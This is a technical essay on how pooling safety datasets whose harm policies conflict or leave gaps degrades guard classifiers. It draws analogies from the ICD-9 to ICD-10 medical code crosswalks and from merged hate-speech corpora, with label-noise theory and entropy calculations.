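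Developers can try to hide the source of each example from the guard during training. Markov and colleagues did something similar for OpenAI's moderation model, which learned from both public datasets and OpenAI's own traffic. They trained the model to represent the two kinds of text similarly, and its performance on the traffic improved. The formula suggests that this method would not resolve conflicts between policies. Even if it worked perfectly, the disputed prompts in the example would go back to a score of 0.40 in every style. The guard would treat the two users alike, but its score would still be an average of the conflicting labels.

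### How a scope gap teaches a guard to pass a harm

When a source's rules don't cover a harm, f_s(x) is 0 for every example of it, just as it would be if the text were safe under those rules. In the three-source example, if only B covers a harm, the text scores 0.30 and the guard passes it, even though the zeros from A and C aren't judgments that the text is safe. *Learning A Unified Named Entity Tagger From Multiple Partially Annotated Corpora* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in merged text corpora, where "Texas" can count as no entity because one corpus has no labels for places.

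The gap does more damage when the other sources contain more unlabelled examples. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic. At that rate, a source with 60,000 ordinary prompts would contain about 24 self-harm prompts. If another source supplied 100 self-harm prompts labelled "unsafe", the score would be 100/124 = 0.81 and the guard would flag them. But safety datasets concentrate on risky topics. If 1% of the 60,000 prompts involved self-harm, there would be 600 unlabelled examples, and the score would fall to 100/700 = 0.14. Safety datasets with narrow taxonomies are therefore a bigger threat here than large samples of everyday chat.

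Adding harm categories to a labelled dataset doesn't necessarily broaden what it counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) trained its guard on WildGuardTrain and used GPT-4.1 to add 14 harm categories. GPT-4.1 categorized only the examples originally labelled unsafe, and everything else became "benign" by default. This saved money, but the new categories can only subdivide what WildGuardTrain already counted as harmful. If one of them covers something that WildGuardTrain's labels treat as safe, the guard learns to call it benign.

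### How policy conflict differs from random noise

It is tempting to treat conflicting labels as noise and expect more data to wash them out. That works for random errors. Suppose that each label has the same chance r of being flipped, and that a share p of the correct labels for some kind of text are "unsafe". Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give a formula for the share after the errors, which in this case is

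p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = 1/2 + (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2).

As long as r is below 50%, the result lies on the same side of one half as p. With 30% of labels flipped, a text that should always be labeled unsafe has an unsafe share of 0.7, and one that should always be labeled safe has a share of 0.3, so the ideal decision boundary doesn't move. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that neural networks can reach this ideal given enough data, but not every method does. In a simulation with 30% of labels flipped, Cannings and colleagues found that two common classifiers came close to the best possible error rate, while a third, linear discriminant analysis, stayed above it however much data it had.

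Even random errors have a different effect when they go in only one direction. If 40% of unsafe labels become "safe" at random while safe labels never change, as might happen when some sources have a scope gap, the share of unsafe labels for a given kind of text falls from p to 0.6p. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 then flags only texts with p above 0.83, so it misses many borderline harms that it would have caught with correct labels.

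Policy conflict concentrates label errors on the kinds of text the policies disagree about. Suppose the developer in the three-source example wants B's policy. On the disputed prompts, 60% of the labels are wrong by that standard, even if the sources agree about almost everything else. Collecting 100 times as many rows in the same proportions would give a more precise estimate of 0.40, but the guard would still pass those prompts.

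Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version of this. They define relative signal strength, which measures how much the training labels reveal about the intended label of a text. For two classes it is

(p′ − 1/2) / (p − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative,

where p is the share of "unsafe" under the intended policy and p′ is the share in the training data. If the developer wants A's policy, p is 0 and p′ is 0.40, so the strength is 0.2. The guard can learn the right answer, but it needs roughly 25 times as much data as it would with clean labels, since the data required grows with the inverse square of the strength. If the developer wants B's policy, the strength is 0, and no amount of data helps.

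Let ε be the share of texts whose signal strength is too low to learn from. Zhu and colleagues show that in the worst case, any method that learns only from these labels exceeds the ideal error rate by at least ε/2, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. Ordinary training that ignores the problem exceeds it by at most ε, plus a similar shrinking term. If 5% of texts are affected, the part of the worst-case excess error that more data can't remove is between 2.5 and 5 percentage points. A cleverer training method can't do much better without extra information, such as which source each row came from or which policy the developer wants.

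The usual accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated data with known correct labels, added annotation errors and trained a neural network on it. With random errors, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its correct predictions were counted as wrong against faulty test labels. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too and could appear more accurate than it was. Changing the amount of data made no marked difference. A guard model's accuracy could be overstated in the same way if its test rows come from the same sources as its training data.

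Real pools probably contain both problems. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets, found that mapping their labels directly to a shared taxonomy "introduces mismatch and noise", and relabelled everything. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had new annotators judge prompts from WildGuardMix, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe/unsafe label. That figure includes ordinary mistakes and judgement calls as well as any conflicts between the two policies. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811. Such a small gain from so many changed labels would make sense if many of the changes were close to random, or if the test sets themselves followed a mixture of policies.

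### How much information the merged label loses

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain one thing remains after another is known. For a harm category C and a merged label Y, it is

H(C | Y) = −Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P(c | y) log₂ P(c | y),

in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. Studies of translation between medical codes use related entropy measures.

Suppose half the texts in a dataset are safe, 20% are violent, and fraud, self-harm and sexual content account for 10% each. The label "safe" leaves no uncertainty about the category. Among the unsafe texts, the four categories make up 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which leaves 1.92 bits of uncertainty. Only half the texts are unsafe, so the average over the whole dataset, H(C | Y), is 0.96 bits. The full category carried 1.96 bits, so merging the labels loses about half the information.

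The same calculation works for grades of severity. In Aegis 2.0, the split between "safe", "Needs Caution" and "unsafe" carries 1.41 bits of information per text. Merging "Needs Caution" into "safe" loses 0.41 bits, and merging it into "unsafe" loses 0.47. The permissive choice therefore preserves slightly more information, but this doesn't show which choice labels the "Needs Caution" texts correctly.

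Merging also discards each label's source, which matters for a binary guard whenever the policies conflict. On the disputed prompts in the three-source example, the source determines the label. Without it, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, equal to the earlier log loss of 0.67 nats. Oesterling and colleagues use the same entropy formula to find BeaverTails examples on which annotators disagree. A high value could come from two clear policies that conflict or from one unclear policy, and the merged labels alone are not enough to tell which.

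### Why a real guard only approximates the formula

Most guards begin as pretrained language models, which can already recognise some harms. When Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B without training it for the task, it flagged 85.8% of harmful requests and 4.4% of benign texts, but only 7.1% of the prompt injections hidden in outside material. On topics with few training rows, a guard probably stays close to its base model's judgments. That could narrow a scope gap for familiar harms such as bomb-making. It would help less with harms the base model doesn't recognise, or with policy questions such as whether swearing counts as harmful.

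Training data is also finite, and the same text seldom appears in several sources, so the guard has to generalise from similar texts. Its score for a prompt therefore depends on which rows it treats as similar. A small guard may fail to separate the sources by style and average their policies instead. If a large guard trains for too long, it may memorise each row's label and score the disputed prompts close to 0 or 1, when the formula gives 0.40. The formula applies only to training that minimises log loss on the labels, so it doesn't directly cover GuardReasoner's second stage, which trains the guard to prefer some of its own answers to others.

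## What have medical-code crosswalks shown about translating between classifications?

Hospitals have had to translate between incompatible classifications on a far larger scale than guard developers have, and researchers have measured the results. In October 2015 the United States replaced ICD-9-CM, the list of diagnosis codes that hospitals and doctors put on insurance claims, with ICD-10-CM. Both are American versions of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The old list had about 14,500 codes and the new one has about 70,000, so anyone comparing patients from before and after the switch needed a crosswalk between the two. None of this research involves guard models, so it applies to them only by analogy.

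### The official mappings

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) spent three years building the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs). For diagnoses, a forward file lists every ICD-9-CM code with its plausible ICD-10-CM translations, and a backward file lists every ICD-10-CM code with its plausible ICD-9-CM translations. CMS's 2009 fact sheet, *General Equivalence Mappings*, compares the two files to a Spanish-English and an English-Spanish dictionary, which are not mirror images of each other.

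The fact sheet calls the GEMs crosswalks, but the official user's guide, CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), says they are not, because the word suggests that the translation is the same in both directions. The user also often has to choose between translations. For example, ICD-9-CM has one code for microscopic traces of blood in the urine, and the forward file lists three ICD-10-CM codes for it. The old code doesn't show which of the three applies, so someone has to check the medical record.

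Some codes can only be translated into a combination of codes. ICD-10-CM has a single code for severe sepsis with septic shock, while ICD-9-CM uses one code for the sepsis and another for the shock. The GEMs have a flag for these combinations and another for codes with no plausible translation.

ICD-10-CM is the longer list, but it is less detailed than ICD-9-CM in some places. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it, and ICD-10-CM has one. ICD-9-CM also separated legal from illegal abortions complicated by shock, which ICD-10-CM does not. Both mappings are many-to-one, so converting a record to ICD-10-CM loses the old distinction.

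Pregnancy codes are even harder to translate because the two lists classify by different things. ICD-10-CM classifies spotting (light bleeding) by trimester, while ICD-9-CM classifies it by episode of care, such as whether the woman had delivered, so neither set of codes is a finer version of the other. Harm taxonomies have the same problem when one classifies a text by its topic and another by the writer's intent.

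### Five patterns of translation

In 2013, Andrew Boyd and colleagues sorted the forward translations into five patterns. Boyd, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses*, applied the same scheme to translations from ICD-10-CM back to ICD-9-CM. The counts in the table are for these backward translations.

| Pattern | Meaning | ICD-10-CM codes | Share |
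|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One code matches one code, in both directions | 4,127 | 5.9% |
| Class-to-subclass | One code matches several narrower codes | 536 | 0.8% |
| Subclass-to-class | Several codes match one broader code | 7,478 | 10.7% |
| Convoluted | The translations are entangled and do not lead back to where they started | 57,013 | 81.7% |
| No mapping | No plausible translation exists | 669 | 1.0% |

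The trade magazine For The Record illustrates class-to-subclass translation with an old code that splits into separate codes for left, right, both sides and unspecified. In one convoluted translation, the ICD-10-CM code for a benign tumour in an unspecified breast translates back to the ICD-9-CM code for a benign breast tumour. But the forward file translates that ICD-9-CM code only to a benign tumour of the right breast. A record translated from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM and back would therefore specify the right breast, even though the original record did not.

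Boyd's group found that 36% of codes were convoluted in the forward direction, but few specialties were close to that average. *Study*, a trade-press account of the 2013 results in Becker's Hospital Review, gives about 5% for hematology and oncology, 42% for infectious disease, and 60% for obstetrics, psychiatry and emergency medicine. A cancer clinic could therefore have made the switch almost mechanically, unlike a maternity ward.

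Which areas are difficult also depends on the direction of translation. Mental disorders and infectious diseases were among the five hardest groups in the forward direction, but diseases of the ear and of the musculoskeletal system replaced them in the backward direction. Injuries and external causes of illness were difficult in both directions and account for 41,745 of the 57,013 convoluted codes in the table.

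A count of codes can also overstate the practical damage, because doctors use some codes much more than others. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* found that 43% of the codes internists commonly used could cause financial or administrative errors, but those codes accounted for only 14% of reimbursements. For rheumatologists, complex mappings affected up to half of office visits. Frequency of use matters for harm taxonomies too, because two of them could disagree about only one category in twenty, and that category could still cover most of what an application's users ask about.

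### How many codes match one-to-one?

Published figures on how directly ICD-9-CM codes translate to ICD-10-CM differ widely. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) states, citing a 2013 review, that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes map one-to-one to ICD-10-CM. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* (Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the codes in a Boston hospital's records, 10,741 ICD-9-CM codes have one ICD-10-CM translation and 5,297 have several.

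Most of the difference comes from whether a match has to hold in both directions. Nikiema and colleagues counted one-way matches, so a code qualifies if it has a single forward translation, even if other codes share it. All seven tuberculosis codes could qualify. Niyirora (2021), in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, also looked at one direction at a time, and his figures imply that at least 75% of ICD-9-CM diagnosis codes have a single forward translation.

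The identity pattern requires two codes to match in both directions. Its 4,127 pairs cover about 28% of ICD-9-CM codes but only 6% of ICD-10-CM codes, because ICD-10-CM has many more codes. The 5% figure is therefore close to the share of ICD-10-CM codes with a two-way match, and someone may have attributed it to the wrong code list.

The 5% could instead refer to exact equivalents. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* notes that more than 90% of the backward translations in the 2009 GEMs were only approximate. CMS also cautions that a one-to-one entry means the file lists one alternative, not that the two codes are identical.

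The figure of 5,297 is probably a count of code pairs, or something similar, rather than codes. Added to 10,741, it gives 16,038, which is more than the number of ICD-9-CM codes that exist. If 5,297 codes each had at least two translations, the mapping table would also need at least 21,335 pairs, but it has 16,421. If the figure does count pairs, fewer than 3,000 ICD-9-CM codes had several translations, and the one-way share was close to 80%.

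A claim that two harm taxonomies share most of their categories needs the same scrutiny. The proportion that match could be high when mapping in one direction and low in the other, and some matches could be only approximate.

### Measuring information gained and lost

The five patterns put a code with two possible translations in the same group as a code with hundreds. Niyirora instead measures the uncertainty of each translation in bits. His simpler measure is

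H(B) = log₂ v,

where v is the number of valid ways to translate the code. Microscopic blood in the urine has three, so H(B) is 1.58 bits. Severe sepsis with septic shock needs two ICD-9-CM codes, but there is only one valid combination, so its H(B) is zero.

His other measure looks at the characters in the candidate codes:

H(A) = −Σ_j Σ_i p_ij log₂ p_ij,

where p_ij is the share of candidates with character i in position j. The three codes for blood in the urine are R31.1, R31.21 and R31.29. They agree on the first three characters, and the last two positions contribute 0.92 and 1.58 bits, for a total of 2.5. H(A) is meant to capture how much a human coder has to look up, since each character that varies corresponds to a detail that the doctor must have documented.

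For diagnoses, the average H(B) is 0.30 bits forward, from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, and 0.07 bits backward. Niyirora interprets the forward figure as information that ICD-10-CM adds, and the backward figure as information in ICD-9-CM that ICD-10-CM no longer captures. Pregnancy and childbirth scored high in both directions, as one would expect when each classification records details that the other omits.

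H(B) treats every translation as equally likely, although Niyirora recommends weighting the scores by how often a hospital uses each code. H(B) can also miss lost distinctions when it is calculated in only one direction. If all seven tuberculosis codes translate to the same new code, each has a forward score of zero, and the translation looks perfect. The loss appears only in reverse, where seven equally likely candidates give 2.8 bits. Reducing harm categories to "safe" or "unsafe" would also score zero going forward, because every category has exactly one target. Conditional entropy captures this loss because it measures how uncertain the category remains once the merged label is known.

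### What happened to disease counts in October 2015

Ellis and colleagues tested whether the switch changed how common diseases appeared to be. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 for privately insured Americans under 65, covering more than 18 million people in every month and 3.4 billion diagnoses in all. In October 2015, the month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses already used the new codes. They found no notable change that month in the age, sex or insurance of the people covered, so a sudden jump in a disease's recorded rate was unlikely to come from a change in the population.

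Researchers and insurers rarely work with tens of thousands of separate codes, so they group them into broader categories. Ellis and colleagues compared three such groupings. The World Health Organization's has 19 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses one with 127 categories to move money between health insurers, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has one with 282. For each category, the researchers fitted one straight line to the monthly rates before the switch and another to the rates after it, adjusting for season. They counted a change of 20% or more as large and corrected for the number of tests.

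| Grouping | Categories | Large immediate jump | Large change in trend | Large total effect by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HHS | 127 | 20 (15.7%) | 12 (9.4%) | 30 (23.6%) |
| AHRQ | 282 | 46 (16.3%) | 27 (9.6%) | 61 (21.6%) |

Heart attacks had one of the largest jumps, rising 131.5% in a month in the HHS grouping but not changing meaningfully in the AHRQ grouping. This happened because HHS began in 2015 to include codes for non-STEMI, a type of heart attack that lacks a particular pattern on the electrocardiogram. AHRQ already included those codes.

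The HHS category next to heart attacks, which covers unstable angina and similar conditions, fell by 31.6% at the same time. Heart attacks gained about 1.2 people per 10,000 a month, and the neighbouring category lost about 0.9. Most of the apparent rise in heart attacks could therefore be patients who had moved from one category to the other.

Diabetes followed the same pattern in the HHS grouping. Cases with chronic complications rose by 92.4% (about 25 people per 10,000), and cases without complications fell by 19.1% (about 22 per 10,000). Under ICD-9-CM, a patient with diabetes and low blood sugar could receive two codes, neither of which would put the patient in a category for complicated diabetes. ICD-10-CM has one code for the combination, and HHS maps that code to a complication category. The AHRQ diabetes categories showed no large change.

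However, AHRQ's grouping was not generally more stable. Its category for "other complications of pregnancy" rose by 66.6%, and its category for "other complications of birth" fell by 58.8%. HHS's category for completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%, partly because HHS no longer counted breech presentation or a previous caesarean as a complication. The two agencies assigned the same new codes to categories differently.

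Some of the changes came from doctors and coders adopting new codes slowly, not from the mappings. Many of the new codes for pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), for example, were rare until 2017. Slow adoption looks like a gradual trend, so it is easier to mistake for a real change in health. The method can also detect a break where the trend only curved, and results for privately insured people may not apply to older patients. Neither limitation explains well why heart attacks more than doubled in one grouping and stayed level in another.

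The 19 chapters were largely stable. Eleven departed detectably from a straight line, but none of the breaks came close to 20%. The chapters were stable because both code lists and all three groupings agree that a heart attack is a disease of the circulatory system, so moving non-STEMI codes between categories never moves a patient out of the chapter. "Safe" and "unsafe" are just as coarse, but harm taxonomies disagree about the boundary between them, so the chapters' stability doesn't show that a merged label would be stable too.

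### When one code becomes three

Many research hospitals convert both code lists into a third system. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model is a shared format for medical records that stores diagnoses mainly as concepts from SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary. In *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, Klann, Joss and colleagues (2019) converted records from Boston-area hospitals into this format for a national study. About 14,000 of the terms they handled each split into two to five new ones.

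ICD-9-CM code V37.0, for example, describes a hospital birth of several babies, some born alive and some stillborn. OMOP translates it into the separate concepts "multiple birth", "live birth" and "stillbirth". Each is true of some part of the event, but a researcher who searches for "live birth" will find this record. Klann and colleagues consider that a potential false match because the original code was about multiple births. A search for "stillbirth" would find the record too.

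A search for all three concepts together would still come close to the original meaning, but the researcher would have to know about the split. A similar difficulty arises when developers apply whole-conversation labels, like those in Aegis, to the prompt and the response separately.

### When patient groups survive translation

The best evidence that translation can work comes from *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (2018), by Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues. They tested whether researchers would still find the same patients after a hospital converted its codes to SNOMED CT. They applied nine existing definitions of medical conditions, each a list of ICD-9-CM codes, to the records of more than 5 million patients in New York. Then they translated the lists, ran them on the converted records and counted the patients wrongly included or missed.

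The researchers translated each list by hand and with several automatic methods. The translations done by hand produced no errors for four of the nine conditions. For the other five, the errors amounted to at most 0.15% of the correct number of patients in the ICD-9-CM records, and at most 0.26% when the test included ICD-10-CM records. These errors are very small compared with the 14% error rate the researchers cite for the diagnosis codes themselves.

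The automatic methods did worse. One looked up the SNOMED CT concept for each code on the list, and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder it wrongly included 1,362 patients on top of the correct 14,399. Another also included every narrower concept under each match. For rheumatoid arthritis, it wrongly added 25,103 patients to the correct 9,655, an error of about 260%.

In the hand-made translations, every error that affected patients came from a many-to-one mapping. The original definition of attention deficit disorder included code 314.0 and excluded the narrower 314.00, but both translate to the same SNOMED CT concept, so no search of the converted data can separate them. The hand-made version was better because Hripcsak and colleagues expected 314.0 to be rare and excluded the concept, which lost 19 patients instead of wrongly including 1,362.

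The researchers had expected small errors because common codes might be better matched between vocabularies. They also reasoned that a patient with a condition usually has several related codes, so losing one doesn't necessarily remove the patient from the group. Their study did not distinguish between these explanations.

The study also had favourable conditions. The researchers tuned and tested their translations on the same hospital's data, and spent between an hour and two days on each list. They wrote the second answer key themselves by judging what the original definitions intended. They note that the few misclassified patients could have been the ones who mattered most to a study, though they saw no sign of this.

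A larger study had more mixed results with a simpler method. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tried to replace the code lists for 276 diseases with one SNOMED CT concept each, plus everything beneath it in the hierarchy. This was possible for 257 diseases. The new definition selected exactly the same patients for 29 of them, and F1 was above 0.9 for 135, just over half of the 257. Hripcsak and colleagues could combine as many concepts as they needed, so the two results are compatible, but the difference suggests that much of their success came from that freedom. Some of the diseases that failed were defined by exclusion, such as "stroke not otherwise specified". Catch-all harm categories would be similarly hard to translate because their contents depend on what the rest of the taxonomy covers.

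Even a good translation needs maintenance when the vocabularies change. Dymshyts (2024) checked how later vocabulary updates had affected a public library of 599 definitions of patient groups, and 343 had changed in at least one way. Updates had added 2,665 source codes to the definitions and removed 854, mostly because the mappings had changed. Many of these changes were improvements, but a researcher who reran an old definition without editing it could get a different group of patients.

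### An acute illness that seemed to disappear

One test probably makes crosswalks look much worse than they are. Phecodes are about 1,900 categories that group billing codes into diseases for genetic research. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* tested whether patients who had a phecode under ICD-9-CM also had it under ICD-10-CM. For chronic diseases, 70% to 75% did, compared with fewer than 10% for an acute disease.

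The mapping may have had little to do with that difference. Almost every American hospital switched lists in the same month, and few could afford to code the same visits under both, so a patient's ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM codes usually come from different periods. Someone with diabetes in 2014 still has it in 2016, but a short infection has normally cleared up by then, so even a perfect crosswalk would score badly on this test for illnesses that don't come back. The figure for chronic illnesses also reflects both mapping errors and patients who did not return or whose doctor did not record the disease again.

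The study's genetic test avoids this problem because it doesn't need the same patient to have the same illness twice. The researchers looked for diseases associated with a gene variant that raises the risk of heart disease. The odds ratio for coronary atherosclerosis, which compares the odds of the disease with and without the variant, was 1.60 under both code lists. Testing the acute disease directly would require coders to assign both kinds of code to the same visits. This kind of test is easier for guard researchers, since annotators can label the same text under two policies.

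### From medical codes to harm labels

The strongest parallel with merging harm labels is mapping several medical codes to one. Hripcsak and colleagues had expert maps, a detailed target vocabulary and time to work by hand, but they still could not separate two codes that shared a target. A merged label has only two targets, so far more distinctions are lost in the same way. Hripcsak and colleagues could return to the original codes because OMOP keeps them next to the translations. A guard developer can do the same only by keeping each source's categories when pooling the data.

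Medical coding also benefited from written definitions, official instructions and trained coders, which are missing from safety data. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix both lack detailed guidelines, so an expert mapping one to the other would first have to guess at both policies. Good documentation would give experts written policies to compare, but it would not settle every disagreement. Boyd and colleagues cite a study in which about 20% of clinicians disagreed about whether GEM translations were clinically correct.

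A pool of merged labels also has no equivalent of the GEMs' "no mapping" flag, which would be the accurate entry for a scope gap. A prompt in the pool usually has only one label, so other labels can't compensate for a bad one, as other codes can when a patient has several that point to the same disease.

The largest difference is that a crosswalk is a table and a guard is a trained model. If the table sends non-STEMI codes to the wrong category, the error affects only the records with those codes, and someone can correct the row. A guard generalises from its training labels, so conflicting labels for one kind of prompt can also change its verdicts on similar prompts, and this can't be fixed by editing a single entry. Neither the 0.26% error rate from New York nor the 131.5% jump in heart attacks can therefore serve as an estimate for guards.

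Nikiema and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because they refitted a predictive model after translating its inputs. They used two standard scores that add up points for a patient's other illnesses to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Translating the same hospital stays from ICD-9-CM to ICD-11, the newest revision, raised the average on one score from 1.37 to 1.63 and on the other from 5.40 to 7.39.

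They then used regression to calculate new points for each illness, once with ICD-10-CM codes and once with the ICD-11 translations. The two sets of points had a rank correlation of 0.31 for one score and −0.11 for the other, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, so an illness that counted heavily under one list could count for little under the other. The fitting method may explain some of this difference, because it drops illnesses one at a time and can drop different ones when the data change slightly. However, the patients' scores before and after translation were fairly well correlated (0.62 to 0.77), so checking the scores alone would have given little indication of how much the refitted models differed.

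## What happened when annotated text corpora were merged?

Researchers who build hate-speech classifiers have been merging incompatible labels for years, and their data is much more like guard data than medical codes are. Each dataset contains posts labelled by human annotators, each team defines hate in its own way, and the merged version often keeps only a yes-or-no label. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) cite a catalogue of 25 hate-speech datasets for English alone.

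Researchers merge corpora mainly because a classifier trained on one dataset often does badly on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews experiments in which older neural networks lost about 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on a different dataset. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the harmless class, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) BERT, a pretrained language model, lost between 2 and 30 points. Differences in slang, topic and definition can all cause such a drop. More varied training data should help with slang and topic, but it can't resolve disagreements about what counts as hate.

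### Six datasets that use the same words differently

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English datasets from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. They began with a small crosswalk, giving categories from different datasets the same standard name when the definitions seemed equivalent. These are some of its entries:

| Dataset | Original category | Standard name |
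|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy (Twitter) | Sexism | Misogyny-sexism |
| Waseem–Hovy | Sexism or racism | Hate speech |
| Amievalita (Twitter) | Misogynous | Misogyny-sexism |
| HatEval (Twitter) | Hate speech | Hate speech |
| Davidson (Twitter) | Hate speech | Hate speech |
| Davidson | Hate speech or offensive | Toxicity |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Identity hate | Hate speech |
| Kaggle | Toxic | Toxicity |
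| TRAC (Facebook) | Overt or covert aggression | Aggression |

Fortuna and colleagues then checked whether categories with the same standard name contained similar texts. They represented each message by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for words with related meanings, and each category by the average of its messages, called its centroid. Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's hate speech and to Kaggle's identity hate, but further from Waseem–Hovy's hate speech. Waseem–Hovy's sexism was closer to Kaggle's general "toxic" category than to Amievalita's misogyny, its supposed equivalent. They concluded that researchers used many definitions for equivalent concepts, which made most public datasets incompatible.

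Centroids are weak evidence for that conclusion because they reflect the topics of the tweets, not the rules annotators used to label them. Two teams could apply the same rule, one to tweets about football and the other to tweets about elections, and get distant centroids. The written definitions are better evidence. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as offensive if it used a sexist or racial slur, and labeled it as sexism or racism. The Davidson annotators were told that no single word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hate speech. A tweet quoting a rap lyric with a sexist slur could therefore count as hateful in the first dataset but not in the second, which is a boundary conflict.

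Bigoulaeva and colleagues found similar conflicts among published labels. In one pair of sentences, both writers want to keep a nationality out. The sentence about Mexicans is labeled "hate" in an English dataset, while "We don't want any Russians here!" is labeled "not hate" in a German one. The researchers chose their pairs to illustrate the problem, so the pairs don't show how common it is.

Labels can also be inconsistent within a dataset. Kaggle's instructions present obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as types of toxicity, so every comment with one of those labels should also be labelled toxic. Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats that were not labelled toxic, among roughly 16,000 comments with at least one label. A developer who reads only the "toxic" column would label these comments safe when merging datasets,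 while one who flags any of the six labels would label them unsafe.

### When "offensive" becomes "hate"

The Davidson dataset shows how much a merge can change a label's meaning. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from an online hate speech lexicon. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) report in *DEFVERIFY* that 5.8% of the dataset is labelled hate speech, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither.

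The two harmful labels exclude each other, so a tweet labelled "offensive" was judged not to be hate speech. Davidson and colleagues separated them on purpose, warning that conflating the two would wrongly brand many people as hate speakers, and they criticised earlier datasets for mixing them.

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reduced sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese to "Hate" or "Neutral". It counted the offensive tweets in Davidson's dataset as hate, which made 83% of that dataset hateful. The original annotators had decided that about 93% of those "hateful" tweets were not hate speech. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) included the same dataset in a different pool, and its counts imply that it dropped the offensive tweets, which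 leaves 25% hate. Keeping those tweets as "not hate" would have given 6%.

Dang and colleagues warn that merging hate, offence and abuse may inflate apparent recall, the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches, on datasets with a broad positive class. On the Davidson tweets, for example, a classifier that caught every offensive tweet and missed every tweet labelled hate speech would still have a recall of 93% against the merged label. This is a realistic worry, because the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had trouble with hateful tweets that contained no slurs.

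Even so, the larger pool produced better scores overall. BERT reached an overall macro-F1 of 71.6 with seven of the datasets and 81.5 with all sixteen. The plain averages over the sixteen test sets were 62.8 and 74.3. Much of the gain came from datasets missing from the smaller pool, such as the three in Spanish. Scores on some other datasets barely changed, and the score on a set of tweets about Covid fell from 81.1 to 78.1.

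BERT scored 49.4 on the Davidson dataset when trained on the smaller pool, which appears to have excluded that dataset, and 91.4 when trained on the larger one. A classifier can quickly learn from the Davidson tweets that routine swearing counts as hate, but it can't easily infer this from other datasets' labels.

By contrast, Qwen2.5-14B, a larger language model, got worse on the Davidson tweets. Before any fine-tuning, it scored 84.9 with an instruction that asked about hateful, offensive or toxic speech. After training on the seven-dataset pool, it scored 74.9. Its overall score rose from 67.8 to 76.1, and Davidson was the only one of the sixteen test sets on which its score fell. Training on the pool seems to have replaced a broad reading of "hate" with a narrower one, though Dang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

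### Evidence that pooling helps

Antypas and Camacho-Collados make the best case for merging. They combined 13 datasets into 83,230 English tweets, of which 33% were hateful. Where a dataset separated hate from offence or profanity, they counted only the hate as positive. In a dataset that labelled only offence, they counted offensive tweets aimed at a group as positive and left out those aimed at individuals.

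They trained four language models on the full pool and on each dataset separately, then averaged the scores over 12 test sets, excluding the thirteenth dataset because it contains only hateful tweets. To check whether models trained on the pool scored higher only because it was bigger, they also trained each model on a sample of the pool the same size as that model's best single dataset. For TimeLMs, a model adapted to Twitter, that meant 1,146 tweets instead of 58,213.

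| Model | Full pool | Small sample of pool | Best single dataset | Small sample, without DEAP | Best single dataset, without DEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The full pool clearly leads for every model. The small sample also leads for every model, but for TimeLMs and RoBERTa its lead depends on one test set, DEAP. DEAP covers prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, a topic the other datasets mostly lack. The last two columns show the averages without DEAP, where the small sample's lead disappears for those two models.

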